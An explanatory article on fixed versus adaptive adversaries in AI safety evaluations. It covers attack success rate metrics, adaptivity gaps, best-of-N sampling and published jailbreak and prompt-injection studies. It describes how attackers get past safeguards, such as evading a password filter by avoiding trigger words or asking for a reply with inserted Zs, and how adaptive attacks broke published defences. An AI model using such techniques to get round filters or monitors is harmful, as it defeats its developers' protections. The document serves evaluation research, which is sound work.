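# Fixed and Adaptive Adversaries in AI Safety Evaluations

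## What separates a fixed attack from an adaptive one?

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI system will do something its developer has tried to prevent, such as giving instructions for a weapon or sending a user's private files to a stranger. Many evaluations include an adversary, a person or program that tries to cause the failure. A fixed adversary sends messages written in advance, while an adaptive one chooses its next message based on the system's answers. Adaptive adversaries usually find more failures, so the same system can look safe in one evaluation and unsafe in another.

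An *open-loop* (fixed) adversary chooses its whole sequence of inputs before the system replies, while a *closed-loop* (adaptive) adversary bases each input on the replies so far. The terms come from control engineering. A boiler on a timer is open-loop because it runs for the same hours whatever the temperature of the house. A boiler with a thermostat is closed-loop because the measured temperature determines when it runs. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research paper on automated testing, calls the usual benchmark routine open-loop: "submit a fixed prompt set, score the responses, and stop."

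### A chatbot with a password

Gandalf is a game in which a player tries to get a chatbot to reveal a secret password. *Gandalf the Red* (2025) describes several layers of defence for it. One instructs the chatbot not to tell anyone the password. Another is a filter that blocks any reply containing the password and any message containing the words "password" or "secret". The *target* is what is being tested, either a model alone or a model with its safeguards. Here, it is the chatbot with its filter. The *judge* is the person, program or other model that decides whether an attack has succeeded. The *attempt budget* is the number of queries, turns or restarts that the attacker may use.

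Suppose a tester runs a fixed attack on ten such chatbots, each with a different password, by sending each one a prepared question. Most of the questions contain a forbidden word, and the filter blocks them. An adaptive attacker starts with the same question but reads the refusal. If a word in the message seems to have triggered the block, the attacker avoids that word in the next message. If the chatbot then answers and the filter withholds the answer, the attacker can infer that it contained the password and ask for a different spelling. *PyRIT* (2024), which presents Microsoft's tool for automated attacks, reports a similar case from the game's second level, where the attacking program obtained the password by getting the chatbot to put Zs in its reply.

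The invented results below show why a comparison of two attackers can mix several advantages.

| Attacker | Messages per chatbot | Reads replies | Knows the filter's rules | Passwords obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single fixed message | 1 | No | No | 1 of 10 |
| Five fixed messages | 5 | No | No | 3 of 10 |
| Adaptive | 5 | Yes | No | 6 of 10 |
| Adaptive and informed | 5 | Yes | Yes | 8 of 10 |

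The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of attacks, or of attack goals, that the judge counts as successes. The *static-to-adaptive gap* is the ASR under an adaptive adversary minus the ASR under a fixed one, on the same target and goals. Between the top and bottom rows, this gap is 70 percentage points. Twenty points are an *attempts effect*, from trying more often without learning anything. Thirty are a *feedback effect*, the part that remains when a blind attacker gets the same number of attempts. The last twenty are a *knowledge effect*, from knowing how the defence works. The split depends partly on the order of the rows, since an attacker who already knows the rules has less to learn from a refusal.

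Published comparisons often change more than one of these things at once. *SIR* (2026), a study of attacks on agents that operate a computer, gives the adaptive attackers ten runs per task and the hand-written template one.

The ASR can be calculated by goal or by attack. If one message worked on each of three chatbots in the second row, the ASR is 30% by goal and 6% by attack, because the attacker sent fifty messages. *ASR@k* removes some of this ambiguity by giving the share of goals on which at least one of up to *k* attempts succeeds. An ASR without a suffix usually means ASR@1, according to *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026). In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) liken mixing such rates to a drug trial that compares three-year survival in one group with two-year survival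 in the other.

The choice of judge can change the measured success rate just as much. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports an experiment that repeated harmful requests without changing a word. The success rate was 100% when the judge looked only for refusal phrases and 50% when a language model graded the answers. Strict judges also make mistakes. For example, a program searching for the exact password would have missed the reply with the Zs.

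Most of the relevant evaluations concern jailbreaks or prompt injections. In a *jailbreak*, a user finds an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker, usually someone other than the user, hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an agent (a model that acts through software tools) will read. These instructions are meant to turn the agent against its user's task. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) treats both as cases of a problem that researchers had already studied for a decade in other kinds of machine learning.

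### The formal definitions

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEMA*, write the distinction down for jailbreaks that take several turns of conversation. In the closed loop, the attacker draws each message as follows:

$$q_t^{\text{adv}} \sim \pi_{\mathcal{A}}(\cdot \mid q,\; q_{<t}^{\text{adv}},\; r_{<t},\; s_{<t}), \qquad t = 1, \dots, T$$

Here $q$ is the goal, a harmful request in plain words, $t$ is the turn number, and $T$ is the total number of turns. The attacker sends the message $q_t^{\text{adv}}$ at turn $t$. The subscript $<t$ marks everything before that turn: the attacker's messages $q_{<t}^{\text{adv}}$, the target's replies $r_{<t}$ and the scores $s_{<t}$. The attacker's policy, $\pi_{\mathcal{A}}$, assigns a probability to every possible next message, and the dot stands for any such message. The sign $\sim$ means "drawn from", and the vertical bar means "given".

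Two further lines complete the closed loop:

$$r_t \sim \pi_{\mathcal{V}}(\cdot \mid q_{\le t}^{\text{adv}},\; r_{<t}), \qquad s = \mathcal{J}(q, r_T) \in \{0,1\}$$

The target's policy $\pi_{\mathcal{V}}$ ($\mathcal{V}$ for "victim") produces the reply $r_t$ from the attacker's messages through turn $t$, $q_{\le t}^{\text{adv}}$, and its own earlier replies. The judge $\mathcal{J}$ compares the final reply $r_T$ with the goal and returns a score $s$ of 1 for success or 0 for failure.

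In the open loop the attacker draws the entire script at once:

$$(q_1^{\text{adv}},\; \dots,\; q_T^{\text{adv}}) \sim \pi_{\mathcal{A}}(\cdot \mid q,\; p_{\text{sys}})$$

The bracket on the left holds the sequence of messages from turn 1 to turn $T$. The new symbol on the right, $p_{\text{sys}}$, is the attacker model's standing instruction, which does not change with the target's behaviour. Only this instruction and the goal appear after the bar, so the script does not depend on any reply or score.

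Under a fixed attack, the target's third reply still depends on the first two turns, so a fixed script can build up context and exploit it. An open-loop attacker can also send a different script each time, because its policy can be random. When $T = 1$, the attacker has no earlier reply to read, so every isolated first message is open-loop and adaptation requires at least a second attempt.

### Where a loop can close

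In the formula, the loop runs inside one conversation, as it does in Crescendo, an attack that gradually escalates its requests over a dialogue. When the target answers each request, its input includes the earlier turns.

An attacker can also adapt across rounds when the target starts each one afresh. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) let an attacking model keep its past inputs, the target's replies and the scorer's feedback, while the target starts each round with only its role, its task and the current input. In the notation above, the earlier turns stay in the attacker's line but drop out of the target's. Each battle ends at the first successful attack or after fifteen rounds, and ASR@15 is the share of battles with a successful attack. In PAIR, an older method, an attacking model also rewrites its prompt after each failed attempt on the target. *Algorithms for Adversarially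 Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that PAIR usually takes no more than twenty queries.

Zhang and colleagues' system adapts across an entire test programme. At the start of each round, it reads the past results, picks a category of risk and an attack strategy, and retrieves a related benchmark case if there is one. A "Challenger" model uses these to build a new test, the target responds, and a judge model grades the response. The system saves the grade and uses it to help choose what to test next. Because the system moves towards categories that have already produced failures, the failure rate it measures does not estimate how often the target would fail in ordinary use.

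Researchers can test and revise an attack while designing it, before the measured attack begins. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) uses "adaptive" in this older sense, for an attacker who adapts to what the defender has done. The attacker studies the defence, guesses where it is weak, builds an attack, looks at why it fell short and revises it. The final attack may still be a single unchanging input. "Adaptive" can therefore mean that the attacker knows the defence or that the attacker reacts to the target's replies, and either may be true without the other.

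Training offers one more place. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and training strengthens whatever earns a high reward, to improve attacker models against a defender. Feng and colleagues do this for scripts. Their attacker writes several complete scripts for one goal, and a stand-in target answers each of them. Another model scores the last reply for its fit to the goal, its risk and its detail, and the reward is

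$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Alignment} \times (\text{Risk} + \text{Detail}).$$

During training, a reply that has drifted from the goal receives little reward, however dangerous or detailed it is. The trained attacker then writes its script open-loop, without seeing any reply from the new target. But its policy was trained using thousands of replies, which helps explain how it could outperform closed-loop attacks in the SEMA experiments.

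*Replay* means running a recorded attack again, unchanged, on the same target or another. A replayed attack reflects what its maker learned from the original target, but it cannot adapt if the new target behaves differently. *Transfer* is an attack's success on a target other than the one it was developed against.

Loops also differ in how much feedback the attacker gets. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who see only the model's final output, those who also see the probabilities or scores behind it, and those with full access to the model's internals. An attacker with full access can calculate which small change to an input would help most, instead of inferring it from the wording of a refusal as an attacker who sees only the output must.

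### Familiar test formats

Prompt sets such as HarmBench and JailbreakBench, two public collections of harmful requests, are open-loop when an evaluator sends their prompts to a model unchanged. Scripted dialogues are also open-loop, however many turns they have. Among attacker models, PAIR uses the target's replies and the trained SEMA attacker does not. Human red teams, people whose job is to make a system fail, normally adapt to the target's responses within and between conversations, and often while preparing their attacks. Their transcripts become a fixed test when someone replays them.

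Repeated sampling is easier to misclassify. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) defines a best-of-N attack as a way of turning a harmful request into a prompt, combined with a search that draws N samples and keeps the first success. The attack stops when the judge marks a reply as a success, but no reply changes the next prompt, so this is an open-loop attack with a large budget. The samples must also be different attempts. If the prompt and the target (including any defence around it) are both deterministic, the attacker repeats the same attempt N times. The paper checks for this by dividing the number of distinct responses by N.

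### The history before language models

Cryptographers have long assumed that the attacker knows how the system works. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher must remain secure even if the enemy obtains it, with only the key needing protection. Modern cryptography also distinguishes an attacker who picks every test message in advance (open loop) from one who picks each message after seeing how the system encrypted the last (closed loop).

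Machine learning researchers came to the same view through a series of failures between 2017 and 2020. They were studying adversarial examples, images altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but a classifier mislabels them. The standard attack computes which small change to the pixels would most increase the network's error, makes that change and repeats. The attack is already a loop, but much depends on which network it runs against.

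*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examined ten methods for detecting altered images. On handwritten digits, one method caught 98.5% of the images that an attack had optimised against the unprotected classifier. When the attack was run on the protected classifier, it succeeded every time, with changes about 10% larger. All ten methods failed against attacks built for them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading conference and found that seven worked by disrupting the signal that guides the standard attack, without removing the classifiers' errors. The paper's attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

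Testing habits improved, though less than they seemed to. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that close to zero defences were tested adaptively in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They still circumvented all thirteen defences they examined. Many of these had been tested with an "adaptive" attack that beat an earlier defence but had not been refitted to the new one. Adversarial examples remain an unsolved problem for images. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) finds no defence that combines scale, provable guarantees and practical robustness.

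Adaptive testing is harder to automate for language models than for image classifiers. Against an image classifier, a short program that followed the network's gradients did better than any human attacker. Gradients are a less reliable guide for text, because text is made of discrete words and a small change of wording can shift a model's behaviour unpredictably. GCG, the best-known gradient attack on text, takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries each) to tune a suffix of twenty tokens, which are words or parts of words. Nasr and colleagues found that, as of 2025, skilled people still routinely beat the automated attacks, but hiring them is expensive.

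The goal had also become vaguer. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that wrong labels are easy to count, but deciding whether text is "harmful" requires a judge, who may be mistaken. They add that nobody has found a natural limit on what an attacker may type. Many evaluators fell back on lists of known jailbreaks and injections, or ran generic attacks on small budgets. The listed prompts had worked against earlier models, but nobody had adapted them to the defence under test. Nasr and colleagues got past twelve published defences by adapting their attacks to each one, although most of these defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations.

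## When should seeing the replies help an attacker?

An adaptive attacker can ignore the replies and send a fixed script. The best adaptive attack therefore succeeds at least as often as the best fixed attack, if both attackers have the same attempt budget, knowledge of the target and choice of messages. Dean, Goemans and Vondrák (2008), in *Approximating the Stochastic Knapsack Problem*, use this argument for a packing problem, where a fixed plan is an adaptive plan that ignores how much space remains. Choosing scripts at random does not help the fixed attacker, because the average success rate cannot exceed that of the best script.

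Seeing the replies helps an attacker only if the attacker is uncertain about how the target will respond. If the target is deterministic and the attacker can simulate it exactly, a fixed attacker does as well as an adaptive one. The attacker can run the adaptive attack on a private copy, record the messages, and send them to the real target as a fixed script. The target replies as the copy did, so the script gets the same result.

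Computer scientists worked this out for online algorithms, which must answer each request before seeing the next. *On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms* (Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues, 1994) compares adversaries who know the algorithm. An *oblivious adversary* writes all the requests in advance, while an *adaptive adversary* sees each answer before making the next request. Seeing the answers can help only if the algorithm makes random choices, because both adversaries can predict every answer a deterministic algorithm will give.

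Their main example is a computer's cache, which holds *K* pages of memory and, when full, must discard one to load another. The usual measure is the number of pages the algorithm loads divided by the fewest loads possible with all the requests known in advance. No deterministic algorithm can guarantee a ratio below *K*. Against an oblivious adversary, a randomised algorithm can achieve 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*K*, which is about 5.2 for a cache of 100 pages. Ben-David and colleagues prove that this benefit disappears against the strongest adaptive adversary, who sees which pages the algorithm discards and whose own loads are counted as the fewest possible in hindsight. The best guarantee for the same cache is then again no lower than 100.

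Seeing a language model's replies helps an attacker who does not know which messages work. It also helps when a random reply stays in the conversation and affects what will work next. If the target starts each attempt afresh and the attacker already knows how often every message works, earlier replies don't help predict whether the next attempt will work, even if they vary randomly. The attacker should then repeat the message that works most often.

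### A target with one of four weaknesses

Suppose a target has one of four equally likely weaknesses, and an attack succeeds only if it matches that weakness. With two attempts, a fixed attacker tries two different weaknesses and succeeds 50% of the time. An adaptive attacker has a 25% chance on the first attempt. If a refusal reveals the right weakness, the second attempt always works, which brings the total to 100%. If a refusal shows only that the first attempt failed, the total is 50%, the same as for the fixed attacker.

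| Attempts | Fixed attacker | Adaptive, refusals reveal the weakness | Adaptive, refusals reveal nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | 75% | 100% | 75% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The gap is zero with one attempt and largest with two. It then shrinks as the fixed attacker works through the list, and it is zero again with four attempts.

The number of weaknesses matters too. With *m* equally likely weaknesses and *k* attempts, where *k* is at least 2 and at most *m*, the fixed attacker succeeds with probability *k*/*m* and the adaptive attacker always succeeds if refusals reveal the weakness. The gap is

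$$1 - \frac{k}{m}.$$

With 100 possible weaknesses and two attempts, the gap is 98 percentage points. It is much smaller if most targets share a weakness. If one of the four weaknesses has a probability of 85% and the others 5% each, two fixed attempts succeed 90% of the time, so feedback can add at most ten points.

Real refusals fall somewhere between revealing everything and revealing nothing. Suppose that a refusal identifies the weakness with probability *r* and is otherwise uninformative. With four weaknesses and two attempts, the adaptive attacker succeeds with probability

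$$\frac{1}{4} + \frac{3}{4}\left[r + \frac{1-r}{3}\right] = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{r}{2}.$$

The first term is the chance of succeeding on the first attempt. The bracket gives the chance of succeeding on the second attempt after a failure, either because the refusal identified the weakness or because the attacker guessed correctly among the remaining three. The gap between the adaptive and fixed attackers is *r*/2, so if refusals identify the weakness one time in five, the adaptive attacker's success rate is ten percentage points higher.

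### What a reply has to reveal

Seeing the replies gives no advantage to an attacker who needs only one success and learns only whether each attempt worked. The attacker stops after a success, so it sends another message only when every attempt so far has failed. An attacker who knows the odds can therefore decide in advance what to send after one failure, after two and so on, and that list is a fixed script with the same ASR@*k*. For example, an attacker can learn from an uninformative refusal that one weakness is ruled out, but a sensible fixed attacker would try a different one next anyway. For a single goal, then, the feedback effect has to come from what the replies contain beyond pass or fail. Across several goals, the attacker can also use a success on one goal to choose what to try on the next.

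One bit per reply can still be enough if it is a clue to something else. Bleichenbacher, in *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS*, showed in 1998 how to decrypt an intercepted message using only a server's error messages. The attacker sends the server altered versions of the encrypted message. Each one decrypts to the secret message *m* multiplied by a number *s* that the attacker has chosen, and the server returns an error unless the result is in the correct format, which begins with two particular bytes. If the server accepts it, the attacker learns that

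$$2B \le (m \cdot s \bmod n) < 3B,$$

where *n* is part of the public key, "mod *n*" means the remainder after dividing by *n*, and *B* depends only on the length of the key. Each acceptance narrows the range of possible values of *m*. Once a single range is left, the attacker picks values of *s* that will cut it roughly in half. Bleichenbacher estimated that a 1,024-bit key would take about 2²⁰ queries, or roughly a million.

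The defence was to make the replies less informative. The attack would have been impractical against a server that also checked the protocol's version number and sent the same error for a wrong version as for a failed decryption. Identical errors are not always enough, because a server that takes longer over correctly formatted messages still reveals which ones they are. Designers of chatbot safeguards face a similar choice, since showing the user a detector's score reveals more than a plain refusal does.

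*Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) measured how more informative replies affected attacks on seven language models. The attacks tried to extract hidden instructions, jailbreak the model or recover text it had been trained to forget. An attack took about a thousand queries when the attacker saw only the answer, about a hundred when the attacker also saw the model's numerical scores for possible next words, and a few dozen when the attacker saw its full written reasoning.

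They also estimated how many bits of information each reply gave about the attack's success. For the adaptive attacks, GCG and PAIR, doubling the number of bits roughly halved the number of queries needed. The fixed attack, which sent paraphrases of prepared instructions, needed far more queries and did not follow this pattern. The fixed and adaptive attacks used different methods, so feedback may not account for the whole difference in queries. The paper's theoretical minimum number of queries is wrong for noise-free replies because it keeps rising as the permitted error falls, even though one such reply can settle a yes-or-no question with certainty.

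Cryptographers define security separately for weaker and stronger attackers. Bellare, Desai and colleagues (1998), in *Relations Among Notions of Security for Public-Key Encryption Schemes*, compare two attackers who can ask for messages to be decrypted. The first must stop asking before receiving the challenge, which is the encrypted message it has to break, while the second may continue afterwards with any message except the challenge. Security against the second attacker implies security against the first, but the reverse does not hold. Cryptographers call the first attack "non-adaptive" because its queries cannot depend on the challenge. The queries may still depend on earlier answers, so the attack is not open-loop in the sense used for AI evaluations.

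### The adaptivity gap

Dean and colleagues proposed a general measure of what feedback is worth. The *adaptivity gap* of a type of problem is the largest possible ratio between the expected result of the best adaptive plan and that of the best fixed plan:

$$\sup_{I} \frac{\text{ADAPT}(I)}{\text{NONADAPT}(I)}.$$

Here *I* is one case of the problem, and "sup" means the smallest number that the ratio never exceeds. This is a worst-case ratio, whereas the static-to-adaptive gap is a difference measured on one test.

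In the packing problem, each item has a known value and a random size, which becomes known only when the item is packed. Packing ends when an item does not fit. Suppose the knapsack has a capacity of 1 and there are three items, each worth 1. Item 1 has size 0.2 or 0.6 with equal probability, item 2 has size 0.8, and item 3 has size 0.4 or 0.9 with equal probability. The best fixed order is 1, 2, 3, which earns 1.5 on average because item 2 fits half the time. An adaptive packer packs item 1 first, then tries item 2 if item 1 was small and item 3 if it was large. This earns 1.75 on average, which is 7/6 of what the best fixed order earns.

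Dean and colleagues proved that the adaptivity gap never exceeds 4 for this problem. Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Stochastic Knapsack*, show that it can reach about 1.37. They also study a version in which an overflow forfeits everything, much as an attacker might lose an account after one detected attempt. The adaptivity gap in that version is between 2 and 8.47, and even a single look at the knapsack can increase the expected value by a factor of up to 1.69.

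The four-weakness example has no such limit. With two attempts and *m* weaknesses, the ratio is *m*/2, which grows without bound as *m* increases. This is because a refusal in the example can reveal which of the other attacks will work, whereas the size of one knapsack item gives no information about the sizes of the others.

Independence is also a condition of the best-known result for *submodular* objectives, those with diminishing returns. Asadpour and Nazerzadeh (2009), in *Maximizing Stochastic Monotone Submodular Functions*, prove that the adaptivity gap is exactly *e*/(*e* − 1), or about 1.58, so the best fixed plan achieves at least 63% of what the best adaptive plan achieves. The result also requires an objective that never falls when the plan adds something, and a matroid constraint, such as a limit on the number of choices. If additions can lower the value, the gap can be unbounded.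 *Adaptivity Gaps for Stochastic Probing* (2016) cites another bound, by Hellerstein and colleagues, of 1/τ, where τ is the smallest probability of some set materialising. This bound is weak when τ is very small.

These conditions could hold for a tester who wants to find the most kinds of failure with a limited number of tests. Each new test can only add to the count, and later tests tend to turn up kinds of failure already found. If the test outcomes were also independent, a well-chosen fixed set would find at least 63% as many kinds of failure, on average, as the best adaptive procedure. With independent outcomes, an attacker who needs just one success would gain nothing from adapting, because the attacker could learn nothing about later attempts from earlier replies.

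### Why a real adaptive attacker can do worse

The dominance argument compares the best possible attackers, but the best adaptive plan can be extremely hard to find. Dean and colleagues describe a packing problem with only 20 items whose best adaptive plan, written as a decision tree, has at least 184,756 endpoints, while a fixed plan is a list of the 20 items. Jailbreak attackers face a similar difficulty. Feng and colleagues point out that planning a whole script means searching over possible messages, while reacting to the target means searching over combinations of messages and replies.

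Replies can also mislead an attacker. Suppose refusals in the four-weakness example hint at one of the three remaining weaknesses but are right only 20% of the time. An attacker who follows the hints succeeds 40% of the time (25% on the first attempt, plus 20% of the other 75%), which is worse than the fixed attacker's 50%. The best adaptive attacker would know that the hints were unreliable and not follow them, but a language model used as an attacker may follow them anyway. Feng and colleagues found that a target's mild early deflections can draw such an attacker into harmless topics until it stops pursuing its original goal.

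In *SEMA-Auto*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) later compared their fixed attacker, SEMA, with adaptive ones. SEMA did better than the best earlier adaptive attacker but worse than SEMA-Auto, a new attacker trained to read the replies and recognise when it had succeeded. On AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, SEMA succeeded on 74.5% of goals with one attempt at each, averaged over five target models. The earlier adaptive attacker reached 53.5% and SEMA-Auto 82.6%.

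SEMA and SEMA-Auto were both trained against the same Llama model. On that model, SEMA, the fixed attacker, was slightly ahead, 79.0% to 77.5%. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which was not used in training either attacker, the adaptive SEMA-Auto led 76.0% to 54.8%. As the theory would predict, feedback seems to have mattered more where the attacker had less prior information about the target, though the two attackers' training also differed in other ways.

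### Which assumptions fail for language models

The theory assumes that the attacker knows the possible weaknesses and their probabilities, but nobody has such a list for a language model. Even with a large budget, a fixed attacker cannot be sure of covering every weakness, and an adaptive attacker cannot calculate what a refusal implies. Attackers can also rarely simulate a model exactly, because many models are available only through their developers' services and most generate text partly at random.

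Independence is also unlikely. When a refusal shows that a filter reacts to a particular word, the attacker learns something about every other message containing that word. The limits of 4 and 1.58 therefore do not apply to jailbreaks, and the gap could be larger.

A fixed script continues after the target has given in, and the later messages in the conversation may lead the target to refuse again. In the *SEMA-Auto* experiments, the fixed attacker's average success rate on HarmBench was 67.4% when only the final reply counted and 83.8% when a success at any turn counted. Some of that difference may come from judge errors, because counting every turn gave the judge more chances to mistake a reply for a success.

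The theory also assumes that the attacker can tell when an attack has worked. Feng and colleagues note that a language model used as a judge can give different verdicts on the same reply, and that an attacker who stops at the first favourable verdict may have found an error by the judge. If a judge has an independent 5% chance of wrongly passing each failed reply, ten failed attempts have a 40% chance of producing at least one false success. An attacker who relies on a poor judge may also stop too early and fail when a stricter judge scores the final reply.

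Finally, an adaptive attacker can need more time and effort than a fixed one to make the same number of attempts. A fixed attacker can send all its messages at once, while an adaptive attacker has to wait for each reply and work out what to send next. Barak and Talgam-Cohen give repeated prompting of a language model as an example of feedback whose cost can rise quickly while the added benefit is often small.

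## How much of a measured gap comes from feedback and how much from extra attempts?

To isolate the attempts, feedback or knowledge effect, an evaluator has to compare two attackers who differ in only one respect.

| Effect | First attacker | Second attacker | Same for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Blind, one attempt | Blind, *k* attempts | Way of writing prompts, knowledge, judge |
| Feedback | Blind, *k* attempts | Reads replies, *k* attempts | Attempt budget, knowledge, judge |
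| Knowledge | Reads replies, does not know the defence | Reads replies, knows the defence | Attempt budget, access to replies, judge |

Nasr and colleagues made the third comparison when they attacked MELON, a defence against prompt injection, with and without knowledge of how it works. Evaluators seldom make the second comparison, so readers often have to work out for themselves how much of a published gap extra attempts could explain.

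### What blind repetition achieves

If every attempt on a goal succeeds independently with probability *p*, all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that at least one succeeds is

$$\text{ASR@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

An attacker that learns nothing between attempts and has a 1% chance of success on each one has a 14% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts, 60% in 90 and 98% in 400.

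The simplest blind attacker sends the same harmful request repeatedly. This can work when the target generates text partly at random, with a setting called the temperature controlling the amount of randomness. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* tested this attack on Llama 2-7B, a small model from 2023, using 50 requests from AdvBench. When the model answered each request once, none of the paper's three judges counted any successes. Repeating each request to get 100 answers at an ordinary temperature raised the success rate to 50% according to the language-model judge and about 42% by an informal hand count.

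Chouldechova and colleagues used the same baseline to re-examine a large comparison of 17 jailbreak methods. That comparison allowed each method about 50 attempts per request but sent the unmodified requests only once. On Llama 2-7B, the best method succeeded on 88% of requests, compared with 31% for the unmodified requests. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each unmodified request 50 times at a high temperature, 83% succeeded. The two papers used different judges, so the remaining five-point difference means little. Many of the 160 requests were also not clearly harmful. Of the ten about political activities, only one asked for something that would clearly have broken the policy the test was based on.

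Extra replies also take little compute. In attacks such as GCG, one search step can take up to a hundred times as much compute as one more reply from the target. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports that drawing more replies from each prompt more than doubled the measured harm for the same total compute and changed which models looked most robust.

### Why the formula overstates success

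The formula applies to one goal with one value of *p*, but some goals are much harder than others. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance per attempt on one goal out of ten and no chance on the other nine. The average is 1%, for which the formula gives 14% after 15 attempts. But the attacker has a 79% chance on the one vulnerable goal, so the expected ASR@15 is 7.9%, and more attempts cannot raise the expected ASR above 10%. When goals differ in difficulty, applying the formula to the average *p* never underestimates the expected ASR, because the formula's value rises more slowly as *p* increases.

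An experiment in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* shows how large this error can be. DeepInception, an attack that puts each request into the same fictional template, succeeded on 32% of goals against the model Vicuna-7B with one reply per goal. With five replies per goal, the formula predicts 85%, but the measured rate was 66%.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* replaces the single *p* with a spread of values, one for each goal. It assumes that they follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For a large number of attempts *N*, this gives

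$$\text{ASR@}N \approx 1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha},$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. With a single *p*, each further attempt reduces the share of unbroken goals by the same factor. Here it takes a doubling of the attempts to do that, and the factor is 2 to the power −α. A small α means that many goals have almost no chance per attempt, so progress is slow. With α = 0.5 and β = 49.5, for example, the average chance per attempt is 1%. The attacker breaks about 43% of goals in 100 attempts and 78% in 1,000, whereas the single-*p* formula gives 63% and almost 100%.

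An evaluator can estimate α from a modest number of attempts and extrapolate. If *n* attempts per goal have given a measured ASR@*n*, the estimate for a larger budget *N* is

$$1-(1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

With an ASR@100 of 40% and α = 0.5, the forecast ASR@1000 is 81%. In the paper's tests, forecasts of ASR@1000 from 100 attempts per goal were off by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12.0 points for a naive baseline.

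Because α differs between attacks, the ranking of two attacks can reverse as the number of attempts grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly changes the text of a request did worse than ADV-LLM, a trained attacker, with one attempt per goal, but better with 15. Neither attack adapted to the replies, so even among blind attackers, a ranking at one attempt does not reliably predict the ranking at 15.

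The target's temperature also affects how much extra attempts help. In experiments by Chouldechova and colleagues, the success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures. The success rate within 49 replies rose with temperature, because more requests had a small chance of success instead of practically none.

### Fifteen rounds against three models

Jain and colleagues ran the largest test of adaptive attackers against recent models in which these questions arise. The attacker remembers earlier rounds and the target does not. The test has 21 scenarios. In one, the target is a coding assistant whose context contains a previous user's password. In another, the target reviews conference papers, and the attacker tries to make it accept one that scored too low. A program checks the output for a specific failure, such as the password or an acceptance. Claude Opus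 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played attacker and target, which gives nine pairings. Each pairing played five battles per scenario, for a total of 945.

The table gives the share of battles that the attacker had won after a given number of rounds, by target.

| Rounds counted | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 3.7% |
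| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 9.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 11.4% |

A test that stopped after the first message would have found almost nothing wrong with these models. But the difference between the first and last rows does not prove a feedback effect, since 15 independent tries with a 1% chance each would produce at least one success 14% of the time, close to the 16.8% for Gemini. For the other two targets, the true first-round success rate may have been above zero even though there were no successes in 315 first rounds. At a rate of 0.6%, there would be a 15% chance of seeing no success in 315 first rounds, yet 15 independent rounds would produce a success in about 9% of battles.

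The choice of scenarios may also have widened the contrast. Jain and colleagues revised their scenarios during development so that successful attacks could emerge over several rounds, and scenarios in which the first message succeeded were less useful for that purpose.

### The same attacker without its history

The comparison that does show an effect of history covers three of the scenarios. Opus and GPT-5.4 attacked each other and themselves, with up to 15 attempts per battle. The attacker saw either its earlier attempts, the target's replies and the scorer's feedback, or none of these. Jain and colleagues found that attackers with the history won 13 of 36 battles, while attackers without it won 0 of 36 in 540 attempts. If history made no difference, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 times.

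The size of the effect is much less certain than its existence. With so few battles, the 95% confidence interval for the win rate runs from 22% to 52% for attackers with history and from 0% to 10% for those without. With history, Opus won 11 of its 18 battles and GPT-5.4 won 2 of 18. In two of these 13 wins, the target approved code that the attacker had already repaired, which is arguably not a failure. In the main experiment, attackers had won 26% of the battles on these three scenarios, against 11% overall, so the difference of 36 percentage points should not be applied to all 21 scenarios.

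Some of the 36 points may come from avoiding repetition and not from the replies. The attackers without history could see neither the replies nor their own earlier messages, so they may have kept sending much the same thing. A fixed attacker can avoid this by preparing 15 different messages. In the earlier example with four equally likely weaknesses, a fixed attacker that tries each in turn always succeeds within four attempts, while one that forgets what it has tried and picks at random each time succeeds only 68% of the time. A third arm, in which the attacker saw its own messages but no replies or scores, would separate the two effects.

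### Memory on the other side

The target's lack of memory favours the attacker. Jain and colleagues measured this effect by letting the target keep the earlier rounds in memory, with Opus as the attacker in three scenarios. With the attacker's instructions unchanged, its success rate fell from 57% (31 of 54 battles) to 31% (17 of 54).

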